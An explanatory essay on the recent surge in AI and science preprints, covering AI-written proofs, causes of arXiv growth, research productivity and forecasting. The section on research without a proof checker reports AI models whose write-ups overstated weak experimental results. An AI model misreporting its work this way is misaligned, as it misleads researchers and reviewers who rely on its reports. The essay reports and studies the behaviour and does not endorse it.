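Using original dates, Woit found a smaller rise. From January to mid-February 2026, hep-th had 928 papers, 13% more than the 820 in the same period of 2025. If the underlying rate had not changed, chance would typically produce a difference of about 42, so the gap of 108 is 2.6 standard deviations. Some of the rise may be ordinary growth. But the listings include only papers that arXiv accepted, and its rejection rate has climbed, so they may understate how many people tried to post.

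The totals also don't show how the papers changed. Kevin Zhou, who commented on Woit's post, tried to skim every paper in one small area of particle physics and kept a folder of those that seemed to be poor AI-generated work. During 2025 he went from adding about one a month to one a week. He hadn't noticed the rise in volume, but he had noticed fewer papers worth discussing. This is one reader's impression, but it is consistent with a modest rise in the total and a larger change in what people were posting.

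### Two landmark proofs in two days

AI also wrote some of the most important papers of 2026. On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two numbers that can be computed from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, they are

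determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

Larger grids have many more terms, but a shortcut keeps the work manageable for the determinant. The new proofs show that the permanent has no such shortcut. Over ordinary numbers, no formula-like procedure can compute it with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the grid.

The next day, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, which Andreas Maier (2026) described in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The exponent measures how quickly the work of multiplying two grids of numbers grows with their size. Doubling the length of each side makes the work 8 times as large with the method taught in schools, but about 4.8 times as large with the best possible method for very large grids. Decades of human work had lowered the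 best known exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to reach 2. In October, OpenAI had published a method that reaches 9/4, and outside researchers had since proved the result themselves. The November paper showed that no method can do better.

Both results came with versions for Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof, although for matrix multiplication the Lean version covered the exponent rather than the whole paper. Readers can therefore trust a checked result without trusting whoever wrote it, but they may still not understand it. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told RMF24 that AI is sometimes very bad at explaining its mathematics to people, and that nobody can look through all the new papers each day without AI tools. Terence Tao warned that releasing discoveries in bulk, without context or explanation, could harm mathematics.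 A new site, Hexagon, collects AI-generated "pre-preprints" that mathematicians still need to check and make sense of.

### Research without a proof checker

Lean can't check whether a machine learning experiment was well designed or whether its result matters. AI has also been much less successful at this kind of open-ended research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Their write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models, which had the advantage of already knowing of the method, came closer but did not fully solve the task.

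Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, but an agent that can do the engineering and write a confident report on a weak result could produce papers that take referees hours to reject.

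STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 because of AI. Its programme committee explained in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that people can now easily write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but each author can submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. In November the public list had 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years.

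## Which causes account for the rise

AI tools are the newest explanation for the growth in papers. Older ones include preprints, benchmarks, competition in computing power, shared code, career pressure and a larger workforce. To compare them, it helps to split the number of preprints into parts that multiply together:

preprints per year = active authors × papers per author ÷ authors per paper × share posted

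Active authors are people who sign at least one paper in a given year. Papers per author is the average number each of them signs, and authors per paper is the average number of names on a paper. The share posted is the fraction of papers that go on arXiv. If 1,000 authors sign 3 papers each, their names appear 3,000 times. With 5 names on each paper, that makes 600 papers, and if they post half of them, arXiv gets 300 preprints.

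Because the parts multiply, logarithms show how much of the growth each one explains:

share of growth = log(change in the part) / log(change in preprints)

A part that doubles while preprints quadruple explains half the growth. A part that holds growth back gets a negative share.

### More authors, in larger teams

*Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) counts authors and papers in all of arXiv's computer-science categories. The table is based on its averages for the first three and last three years of the period. For now, the table leaves out the share of papers posted there, because the figures cover only authors who posted on arXiv.

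| Part | 2010–2012 | 2023–2025 | Change | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active authors on arXiv | – | – | 14.3-fold | 106.5% |
| Papers per author | 1.54 | 2.36 | 1.53-fold | 17.0% |
| Authors per paper | 2.64 | 4.75 | 1.80-fold | −23.5% |
| Preprints | – | – | 12.2-fold | 100% |

The number of authors grew faster than the number of preprints. The average author signed more papers, but team size grew even more, so the average author's output fell from 0.58 papers a year to 0.50 if co-authors split the credit for each paper equally. Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025), in *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, found a similar increase in team size, from 2.6 authors per computer-science paper in 2000 to 4.6 in 2024.

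The eight AI categories show the same pattern, but faster. Their preprints rose about 42-fold, doubling every 2.4 years, and the number of authors rose about 46-fold. Mathematics preprints took about 12 years to double, and faster growth in the number of AI authors explains 97% of the difference.

### How many of the authors were really new

Established researchers who start posting on arXiv count as new authors there, so the table above treats a rise in the share of papers posted there as a rise in the number of researchers. Data from DBLP, a database of computer-science journal articles and conference papers, can roughly separate the two. Its count of formal papers doubled from 2010 to 2023, while arXiv's computer-science preprints rose 12.3-fold. The next table applies the whole formula to Li and colleagues' figures, using DBLP's authors instead of arXiv's.

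| Part | Change, 2010 to 2023 | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Active authors in DBLP | 2.5-fold | 36% |
| Papers per author | 1.10-fold | 4% |
| Authors per paper | 1.35-fold | −12% |
| Preprints per formal paper | 6.2-fold | 72% |
| Preprints | 12.3-fold | 100% |

By this count, the habit of posting explains nearly three quarters of the growth, and additional people explain about a third. The ratio of preprints to formal papers only approximates the share of papers posted, because some preprints never appear in a journal or at a conference. But other evidence supports this result. About three quarters of the people who first posted a computer-science paper on arXiv between 2010 and 2024 had already published something elsewhere.

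Preprints were already common by 2017 at the main machine-learning conferences, so more of the growth since then probably came from additional people. ICLR's submission count doesn't depend on arXiv, and the number of people submitting there rose 25-fold from 2017 to 2025, slightly more than the number of submissions. But some of these people may have switched from other conferences. A full calculation for AI alone would need a count of AI authors outside arXiv, made the same way at both dates.

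The people publishing also change quickly. arXiv had about 156,000 active computer-science authors in 2021 and 309,000 in 2025. More than half of the 2021 authors posted nothing in computer science in 2025, and two thirds of the 2025 authors had posted their first computer-science paper since 2021. Authors active in both years raised their output by 41%, with credit for each paper split equally among its authors. Some of them had probably only become more senior, since a doctoral student in 2021 might have been supervising several by 2025.

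### China and the companies

Many of the additional researchers work in China. Dmytro Lopushanskyy attributed 43.7% of ICLR 2026's accepted papers to mainland China, 31.9% to the United States and 7.7% to Hong Kong, according to 鉅亨網's *AI研究格局巨變*. The United States still led among the papers chosen for talks, with about 40% to China's 30%.

Stanford HAI found a similar shift among the 100 most-cited AI publications of each year. The number with a Chinese author rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024, while the number with an American author fell from 64 to 46. In the wider AI literature, China had 17.8% of publications in 2024 and the United States had 7.3%, but the country was unknown for 39%, so the true shares could be much higher. These figures don't measure how much of the growth came from China. Calculating that would require China's share of the same body of papers in an earlier year, counted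 the same way.

China has trained more researchers. Its yearly intake of doctoral students across all subjects has nearly doubled since 2019 to 200,000, partly because graduates who can't find jobs stay at university, according to The Economist's *China’s universities are rich. But they're getting squeezed*. The number of AI preprints doubles about three times as fast, so the larger intake can explain that growth only if AI also attracted a rising share of the students.

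Companies can't have written most of the additional papers. They produced 11.5% of AI publications in 2024, by Stanford HAI's count, which leaves out papers with unknown affiliations. Even if companies had published nothing in 2013, they would account for only about a fifth of the increase since then. Their indirect effect may be larger, because well-paid jobs attract students to the field, but it is hard to measure. Stanford HAI's data on AI researchers doesn't cover China, a serious gap for a question about the global workforce.

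### Papers as hard currency

On October 16, 2026, Han Xiaoguang, an associate professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, and more than 100 other researchers published a "slow research" initiative. It asked professors not to select graduate students by how many papers they had published. 张 (2026) reports in *创新谈丨让想做“慢科研”的人能慢下来* that the signatories also promised not to screen doctoral applicants by paper count and to look at how deeply applicants understood their work.

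*一份“慢科研”倡议和一群慢不下来的本科生* (侯, 2026) describes an undergraduate whom Han interviewed for a place in his research group. The undergraduate was just starting the third year and had submitted a paper to ICLR as first author, but couldn't clearly explain what problem it addressed or what was new about it. A doctoral student had supplied the idea, and the undergraduate had run the experiments in two months. The undergraduate had heard that Hong Kong's doctoral programmes expected three papers at top-ranked venues.

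Many people welcomed the initiative at first. Then students noticed that the signatories included professors who had rejected them and some who published a great deal themselves. Critics said the professors had got in themselves and were now shutting others out. Qin Li, who had won a graduate place at Zhejiang University, said that slowing down was impossible when professors were so hard to reach. To protect colleagues from the argument, Han stopped adding names to the list.

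One student, Cheng Zhenfei, told a supervisor that he wanted a first-author paper to help him get into graduate school. By the time he applied, he had one paper accepted at a top-ranked conference and two more under review. He still sent over 300 emails to potential supervisors and worked online for six research groups at once, Hou reports. A student who slows down alone in such a competition loses. A promise from 100 professors doesn't change much while applicants can't tell how other professors choose students.

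Even the rumoured threshold may not be real. Xue Tianfan, one of the signatories, had heard the same three-paper figure when he applied to a North American university years earlier. He worked towards it and later realised that his supervisor had never required it.

Pressure to publish is much older than the recent growth, so it can explain the rise only if it has increased. There is some evidence of this in China, where academics often need a grant to be promoted, and the success rate for the main government research grants fell from 22% in 2013 to 12% in 2025. For students, the evidence is mostly stories like Cheng's.

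The formula can't isolate career pressure either. It counts an undergraduate who publishes to get into graduate school as an additional author, and a colleague who adds a name to someone else's paper as a larger team. Of the computer-science authors on arXiv who received less than a quarter of a paper's credit in 2025, 90% had signed a single paper with at least five names on it. The pressure doesn't seem to have made every established researcher write more. Li and colleagues followed researchers who were in the top 5% for first-author papers in 2018–2020. From 2021 to 2025, these researchers' average output rose by about a third, but the median stayed at two papers a year.

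### Checking each cause against the dates

| Proposed cause | When the timing fits best | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Preprints | 2007 to about 2020 | Shorter lag, and more papers on arXiv |
| Benchmarks | 2010–2015 and 2018–2019 | Shorter gaps between records |
| Competition in computing power | Since about 2012 | More large models, mostly from companies |
| Open code and weights | Since 2012, especially since 2023 | Shorter lag |
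| More researchers and career pressure | The whole period | More papers |
| AI tools | Since late 2025 | More papers, most clearly outside AI |

The field would have grown even without preprints, although arXiv's AI categories would not have. The number of formal computer-science papers doubled anyway, and far more people would still have submitted to ICLR.

The number of named GANs rose twelvefold in 2016, even though researchers had no equivalent of the ImageNet contest for generated images. A field can therefore grow quickly without a shared benchmark, although having one can help.

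Competition in computing power fits the landmark papers better than it fits the total number of papers. The number of notable models levelled off in 2023, but AI preprints have kept growing fast since then. If the competition drove the number of papers, preprints should have levelled off too. Expensive models do give other researchers something to study, as BERT did, but hundreds of papers can come from one release.

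Shared code has grown much faster than the literature. Stanford HAI counted 1,549 AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2011 and about 5.6 million in 2025, a 3,600-fold rise. AI publications grew only about 2.5-fold from 2013 to 2024. The comparison is loose because many of the GitHub projects are personal experiments and the site became more popular, but it gives little reason to think that more shared code leads to proportionally more papers.

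### When AI tools became visible

LLM writing tools can't have caused the growth before 2022. To look for a later effect, Contaldi (2026) fitted growth trends to arXiv's monthly totals and searched for dates when the trend changed, without using software to detect AI writing.

From January 2022 to November 2025, the number of papers outside computer science grew by 8.1% a year, close to arXiv's long-run rate of 9%. ChatGPT came out during that period, so if chatbots increased the number of papers in those fields, the effect was too small to see. The trend changed in early 2026, a few months after companies released models that could work on long tasks with little supervision. From December 2025 to September 2026, the number of papers outside computer science was 17% above its earlier trend.

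Mathematics changed the most, and the same formula shows how.

| Part | September 2025 | September 2026 | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active authors | 8,267 | 13,536 | 67% |
| Papers per author | 1.11 | 1.27 | 18% |
| Authors per paper | 2.33 | 2.09 | 15% |
| Preprints | 3,945 | 8,203 | 100% |

If mathematics had kept growing at its earlier rate of 7.3% a year, it would have had about 4,200 preprints in September 2026. It had about 4,000 more than that, and the excess made up a tenth of everything arXiv received that month. Mathematics teams also shrank, and single-author papers increased 2.7-fold. In computer science, by contrast, teams had been growing for more than a decade, which held down the number of papers. This difference makes it less likely that AI tools caused most of the earlier growth in AI papers, though experiments may need more people than proofs do.

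The differences between fields are also consistent with AI tools contributing to the rise. In high-energy physics, growth in theory papers rose from 4% in the first nine months of 2025 to 22% in the same months of 2026, while growth in experimental papers slowed from 14% to 11%. AI tools could explain this difference because agents can do theoretical calculations but can't run a particle collider. However, in the one survey Contaldi could use, mathematicians were the least likely to have adopted a popular coding agent. Contaldi also concedes that an unrelated change in theoretical fields would produce the same pattern, but doesn't know of one.

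An AI agent, Claude Opus 5.5, collected the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft of Contaldi's paper in under four hours. Contaldi interacted with it about 60 times and thinks the work would otherwise have taken at least a week.

AI research itself shows no such break. The general AI category, cs.AI, had been growing by 47% a year and stayed close to that trend in 2026, while the language category fell below its own trend. The number of papers in cs.AI, including cross-listed ones, roughly doubled between the first nine months of 2024 and the same months of 2026, so the sixfold rise Avasthi reported looks doubtful.

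That doesn't rule out an effect from AI tools. A growth rate of 47% is hard to sustain, and the tools may have kept it going when it would otherwise have slowed. Many of the preprints from ICLR's late-September surge may also have reached arXiv only in October, after the period Contaldi analysed. The best sign of an effect in computer science before then is a small one: increases in papers per first author explained about 9% of the growth in preprints from 2022 to 2025, compared with about 1% of the growth between 2010–2012 and 2021–2023.

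### What shortened the lag

The time between a result and the research that builds on it depends less on the number of researchers than on how soon they can read the result and how much of the original work they have to repeat.

Early release can let follow-on work begin months sooner. If DeepSeek had kept R1 private until the Nature version came out, the first follow-on work would have had to wait about eight months instead of four days. Researchers may also need a model's weights, not just a paper, to build on it. OpenAI published a report on GPT-4 a day after Stanford researchers released Alpaca, but it withheld the weights, so outside researchers could not build on GPT-4 as they had on LLaMA.

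Growth in the number of papers can also shorten the measured lag before a paper's first citation, even if no researcher responds any faster. When the number of papers doubles every 23 months, next year's papers outnumber this year's by about 44%. If researchers keep citing last year's work at the same rate, this year's papers will collect about 44% more citations next year than they would in a field of constant size, and their first citations will tend to come earlier. Part of the fall that Tang and colleagues measured could therefore come from volume. About 70% of the AI preprints in their data received a citation within three years, and that share stayed roughly the same from 1993 to 2017 even as the first citation came sooner.

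## Whether more papers have meant faster progress

Researchers have reasons to publish more whether or not the extra papers help anyone. The usual argument that they do help is that every paper has some chance of containing an important idea, so more papers should mean more important ideas. Chu and Evans (2021) call this the "more-is-better" view in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*.

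More papers mean faster progress only if the share with good ideas holds up as the field grows, the reported advances are real, and other researchers notice them. Each new advance must also improve the technology about as much as earlier ones did.

### Research productivity

Economists test this last assumption by comparing what research achieves with the effort that goes into it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity, so that

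research productivity = growth rate of output / research effort

Output can be any measure of a technology, such as how many transistors fit on a chip. That number has grown by about 35% a year since the early 1970s, but keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. Research productivity in chips has therefore fallen by about 94%.

Suppose a technology improves by 50% a year, while the number of researchers starts at 100 and doubles every two years.

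| Year | Researchers | Yearly improvement | Improvement per 100 researchers | Level of the technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50% | 50 points | 1 |
| 2 | 200 | 50% | 25 points | 2.3 |
| 4 | 400 | 50% | 12.5 points | 5.1 |
| 10 | 3,200 | 50% | 1.6 points | 58 |

After ten years the technology is 58 times as good and still improving at the same rate, but research productivity has fallen 32-fold. The extra researchers haven't sped up progress, though it might have slowed without them.

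Some people dispute whether a constant percentage is the right standard. In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Clancy gives the example of cooks who invent one new recipe a year. Their growth rate is 10% when there are 10 recipes and 1% when there are 100, even though inventing a recipe is no harder than before. A chapter published by the OECD describes the same dispute over crop yields, which can rise by a constant amount each year while their growth rate falls. Clancy replies that economists' growth models already allow for this, because in those models a constant number of researchers can sustain a constant growth rate as their equipment improves.

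### Returns to research in machine learning

Clancy also describes a 2020 master's thesis in which Tamay Besiroglu applied this approach to machine learning. Besiroglu measured effort by the number of different authors who published on a topic, and progress by benchmark results, including 56 measures for computer vision. The number of vision researchers rose about tenfold, but progress did not speed up, so productivity fell to roughly a tenth of what it had been. Language processing and machine learning on graphs showed the same pattern.

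Whether progress seems to speed up can depend on how one measures gains on a benchmark. From 2012 to 2015, the ImageNet winners cut the top-5 error by 9.4, 4.7, 5.0 and 3.1 percentage points, which looks like a slowdown. As shares of the remaining error, though, the cuts rose overall from 36% to 46%, which looks like a slight acceleration. Accuracy can't go above 100%, so gains in percentage points have to shrink eventually, however good the research is.

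Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, avoided this ceiling by measuring efficiency, meaning how little computing a program needs to reach a given result. They used the equation

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

where A is efficiency, I is research effort and θ is a constant. A higher β means that improvements get harder to find as efficiency rises, and a higher λ means that extra effort helps more. The ratio λ/β is the number of times efficiency doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of effort. For computer vision, where efficiency doubled every nine months from 2012 to 2022, they put the ratio at about 1.4, with a 90% interval from 0.8 to 2.4.

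The median estimate of β for computer vision is close to 1, which suggests that more researchers do help, but that their number has to keep growing for efficiency to keep doubling at the same pace. With a β of exactly 1 and a fixed number of researchers, efficiency rises by the same amount every year. If efficiency had been doubling every nine months when the number of researchers stopped growing, the next three doublings would take 13, 26 and 52 months.

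Erdil and his colleagues call these results tentative, since the vision estimate rests on a single figure for ten years of progress. A more basic problem is that when effort and output both grow exponentially, the data allow a comparison of their growth rates but can't show that one caused the other. In the figures Bloom and his colleagues used for the whole US economy, effort and output are so closely correlated that 67 years of data provide only about as much information for separating β from λ as three independent observations. Erdil and his colleagues found only weak evidence in those figures that the number of researchers affected output at all.

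The evidence is better for Stockfish, a chess program whose developers' testing effort rose and fell more irregularly. Dividing the program's rate of improvement by the growth in testing effort gave 2.4, while the full analysis gave 0.8. A forecaster who divides the growth of AI capabilities by the growth of AI papers could be wrong by as much.

### Papers as a product of computing power

Douglas and Verstyuk treat papers as a result of research rather than a sign of effort. They model output as

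output = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

where K is total computing power, L is the number of people doing the work, and A covers everything else. The exponents come from US industry statistics, which show that pay makes up about 80% of the value added in scientific research and development. If only computing power grows, each doubling raises output by 15%, so output doubles after five doublings. Computing power doubled about every two years, which would explain why AI papers and patents doubled about every ten.

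This explanation works only if the workforce grows slowly. If the number of researchers also doubled every ten years, output would double about every five and a half years. Douglas and Verstyuk measured labour by the number of computer scientists and systems analysts in the United States, which grew much more slowly after 2000. The number of people posting AI papers worldwide has grown far faster than that.

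Douglas and Verstyuk also combined 8,858 benchmarks into one index, which doubles every two and a half to three years. By their count, progress has outpaced papers, which would suggest that each paper achieves more than before. But the index also rises when researchers add new benchmarks, and it gives more weight to popular ones, so it partly measures how active the field is. The comparison also depends on which papers one counts, since AI preprints on arXiv have recently doubled faster than the index.

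AI's growing share of the world's computing power may also help explain the gap. Nvidia's revenue equaled 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18% in 2022. The model holds AI's share constant, so it probably understates how much computing power AI researchers gained.

### Advances that disappeared on inspection

Many papers report improvements that later tests don't confirm, as Lucic and his colleagues found with GANs and others found with reasoning models. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) examined metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together, for example to match two photographs of the same face. Papers from the previous four years had often claimed to more than double the accuracy of ten-year-old methods. Musgrave and his colleagues concluded that the real improvements over time were "marginal at best".

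One cause was that researchers changed other things along with the method. A widely cited 2017 paper used a network called ResNet50, while the competing methods used GoogLeNet. Even before any metric learning, ResNet50's closest match for a bird photograph was correct 48.7% of the time, compared with 41.1% for GoogLeNet. The code for a 2019 paper included an adjustment that added two percentage points, which the paper never mentioned.

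Most of the papers also used settings chosen by checking results on the test images, which gives the same kind of advantage Baidu gained from its extra ImageNet submissions. Some of the scores were poor measures too. On a dataset with about 20,000 categories, untrained networks with random weights got around 81 out of 100 on one popular score.

Musgrave and colleagues then gave every method the same network and tuned each one without using the test images. Most methods performed about equally well. At least one later paper, *Learning Intra-Batch Connections for Deep Metric Learning* (2021), used the same tuning procedure to check its own results. Metric learning is a small area, so the study doesn't show how common false gains are in AI as a whole.

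### Two changes behind most of the efficiency gains

Real improvements also differ greatly in size. By one estimate, better methods made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the sources of that gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

Researchers started with a small modern Transformer, replaced its newer components with older ones, and measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same score. Most individual changes made less than a 1.5-fold difference. The modern network was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older design it replaced, but multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times. The improvements partly overlap, so multiplying the gains reported in separate papers will overestimate the total.

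The researchers then trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with computing power. The table shows their extrapolation of that trend to 2023 training budgets, with shares calculated from logarithms.

| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
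| All other changes counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

Two changes account for 88% of the explained gain. This gain is 6.5 times smaller than the estimated 22,000-fold total, and the rest may come from better training data or many small innovations. Even if small innovations made up the whole difference, the two large changes would still account for over 70% of the total.

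These figures depend on a long extrapolation, because the largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large Transformers but not large LSTMs, which might have done better with as much tuning. The study that produced the 22,000-fold estimate, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), instead fitted a statistical model to results from 103 Transformers and 127 other models. It attributed a sevenfold gain to the Transformer, or about 20% of the total, and found no clear slowdown in progress afterwards. Gundlach and colleagues quote a 60-fold gain from the same study, which would make the share about 41%.

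On any of these estimates, a single design accounts for a large part of a decade's progress in training efficiency, which weakens the idea that progress rises in step with the number of papers. The other papers could still be useful, because efficiency leaves out work that made training more reliable or taught models to follow instructions, and nobody knew in advance which design would work best. An idea like the Transformer may look unimpressive in a small experiment, so a team without much computing power could publish the next one without realising how good it was.

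### Attention in a crowded field

Chu and Evans think a flood of papers makes it harder for good ideas to find readers, for two reasons. Overloaded readers and reviewers judge new work by how it relates to papers they already know, which discourages unusual ideas. New ideas also compete with one another for attention, so none gets enough to spread through the field.

To test whether more papers have meant faster progress, one study analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects, of which AI was one of the ten largest. When electrical engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations. At 100,000 papers a year they received 16.7%, while the share going to the less-cited half fell from 43.7% to just over 20%.

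The leading papers also became harder to displace. Chu and Evans compared each subject's 50 most-cited papers with the next year's list, using a correlation in which 1 means the order stayed the same. The expected correlation was 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in one with 100,000. Meanwhile, the share of papers they classed as disruptive, which later authors tend to cite instead of earlier work, fell from 49% to 13%.

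Large fields also tend to be old, so age could explain the pattern. Chu and Evans compared the effects of size and age in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*. After they controlled for the year and for differences between subjects, a tenfold rise in papers still raised the correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. This increase is a little over a third of the one in the simpler comparison. They acknowledge that their analysis can't rule out other causes.

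AI may be an exception. A blog post about the study, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), called the study's argument plausible but suggested that new tools can still spread quickly when a small lab can check that they work, citing deep learning as an example. That fits the ImageNet contest, where one clear win changed most teams' methods within two years.

Citation ages also suggest that AI's leading papers were changing. Nguyen and Eger's *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (2024) measured the age of the work cited in about 300,000 arXiv papers from 2013 to 2022. In four AI categories, the average age fell from about 12 years to below 7. It hardly changed in other areas of computer science, and rose in the mathematics and high-energy physics categories studied. If AI researchers had kept citing the same papers, the average age would have risen.

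Part of the fall comes from an unusually high starting figure in cs.AI, where the average dropped from 17.6 years to 12.2 between 2013 and 2014 alone. Without that category, the average falls from 10.5 years to 6.6. The decline had almost stopped by 2022.

Nguyen and Eger think that citations get younger because new knowledge quickly makes old knowledge outdated. Growth in the number of papers could have the same effect. If the number doubles every T years and authors pick earlier papers to cite at random, then once growth is steady,

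average citation age = T / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 × T

If the number of papers doubles every 8.5 years, their average age is about 12 years. If it doubles every 4.7 years, the average is just under 7. Faster growth could therefore explain the whole fall, even if old papers were as useful as ever.

AI tools may narrow what researchers in other fields work on. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to find about 311,000 papers that used AI among 41.3 million natural science papers. Researchers who used AI published three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. But the AI papers covered a 4.6% narrower range of topics than a similar sample of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another.

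Hao and colleagues compared papers that used AI with papers that didn't, so their results don't show that science as a whole has narrowed. Only 0.75% of the papers used AI. They suggest that scientists use AI where data are plentiful, which would concentrate their work on established topics, but they can't establish cause and effect. They also left out computer science, so their results don't directly apply to AI research.

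### Faster progress on a new test

AI capabilities have still advanced quickly. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test of interactive puzzles. People could solve all the puzzles, while leading models scored under 1%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

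The standard score is the fairer comparison with March, and a rise from under 1% to 70.3% in eight months is hard to reconcile with a stagnant field. But it doesn't show that progress has sped up, because designers usually build new benchmarks from tasks that current models fail. Scores therefore start near zero and can climb steeply once models become capable enough.

Progress can also be rapid while research productivity falls, as long as effort grows fast enough. In AI, effort includes computing power as well as people. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, by Epoch AI's estimate. If spending grows that quickly, capabilities can improve faster even if each dollar buys less improvement. The leading companies publish too little about their methods for outsiders to tell how much of the gain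 came from new ideas and how much from more computing.

### A forecast from 16,625 abstracts

Paper counts can help predict things that depend directly on papers, such as how many reviewers a conference will need. They can also show which topics are attracting researchers. They are much less useful for predicting which method will succeed.

In *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (January 2019), Karen Hao reported MIT Technology Review's analysis of how often particular words appeared in every abstract in arXiv's AI section up to November 18, 2018. Terms from rule-based AI, such as "logic" and "constraint", had become less common, while "data" and "network" had become more common. Neural networks had overtaken other machine-learning methods in the 2010s, and interest in reinforcement learning had risen in the previous few years.

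Those trends were real, and reinforcement learning later became important for training reasoning models such as R1. But the article also suggested that the era of deep learning might soon end. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos had pointed out that a different technique had dominated in each decade since the 1950s, and he expected the pattern to continue in the 2020s. Instead, large language models made deep learning even more dominant.

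That prediction came from a historical pattern with only about six examples, and the word counts didn't support it, since mentions of neural networks were still increasing. The data also left out much of the relevant work, because most papers about language models are filed in other arXiv categories. OpenAI had already released GPT and Google had released BERT by the time the data collection ended.

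Even complete counts of papers tend to rise after a breakthrough rather than before it, as they did with AlexNet and the original GAN. They also can't show that a better method is about to appear. The number of named GANs was still growing in 2018, three years before diffusion models outperformed them.

### What forecasters measure instead

Many forecasters start with the computing power used to train models, because experiments link it to performance and companies have to plan for it years ahead. In the studies Douglas and Verstyuk reviewed, performance typically rises with training compute raised to a power between 0.05 and 0.15. With a power of 0.1, ten times as much compute improves performance by 26%, and doubling performance takes about 1,000 times as much. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that training compute for notable models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. At that rate,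 a 1,000-fold increase takes a little under five years.

A calculation like this can't show which tasks a model will be able to do, because performance here means a technical score, such as how well the model predicts text. Forecasters therefore also follow benchmarks and tests of practical work. In November 2026, for instance, Epoch AI tested how well six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, did real work.

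Forecasters often add a separate trend for better algorithms to the trend in computing power, but work by Gundlach and his colleagues suggests that this can count the same growth twice. They consider a series of Transformers that use only part of the network for each token, each trained on more compute than the last. These models appear to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but they stay about twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers. The yearly gain appears only in the first comparison because the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with compute. If most algorithmic progress works this way, slower growth in computing power would also slow algorithmic progress.

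Forecasts based on the number of researchers may become less reliable as AI takes over more of the research. *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that human researchers become less productive because they have to learn more and more before they can contribute to AI. An AI that could absorb the literature almost instantly wouldn't have that disadvantage, so a forecast that counted it as one more human researcher would underestimate how much it could speed up progress.
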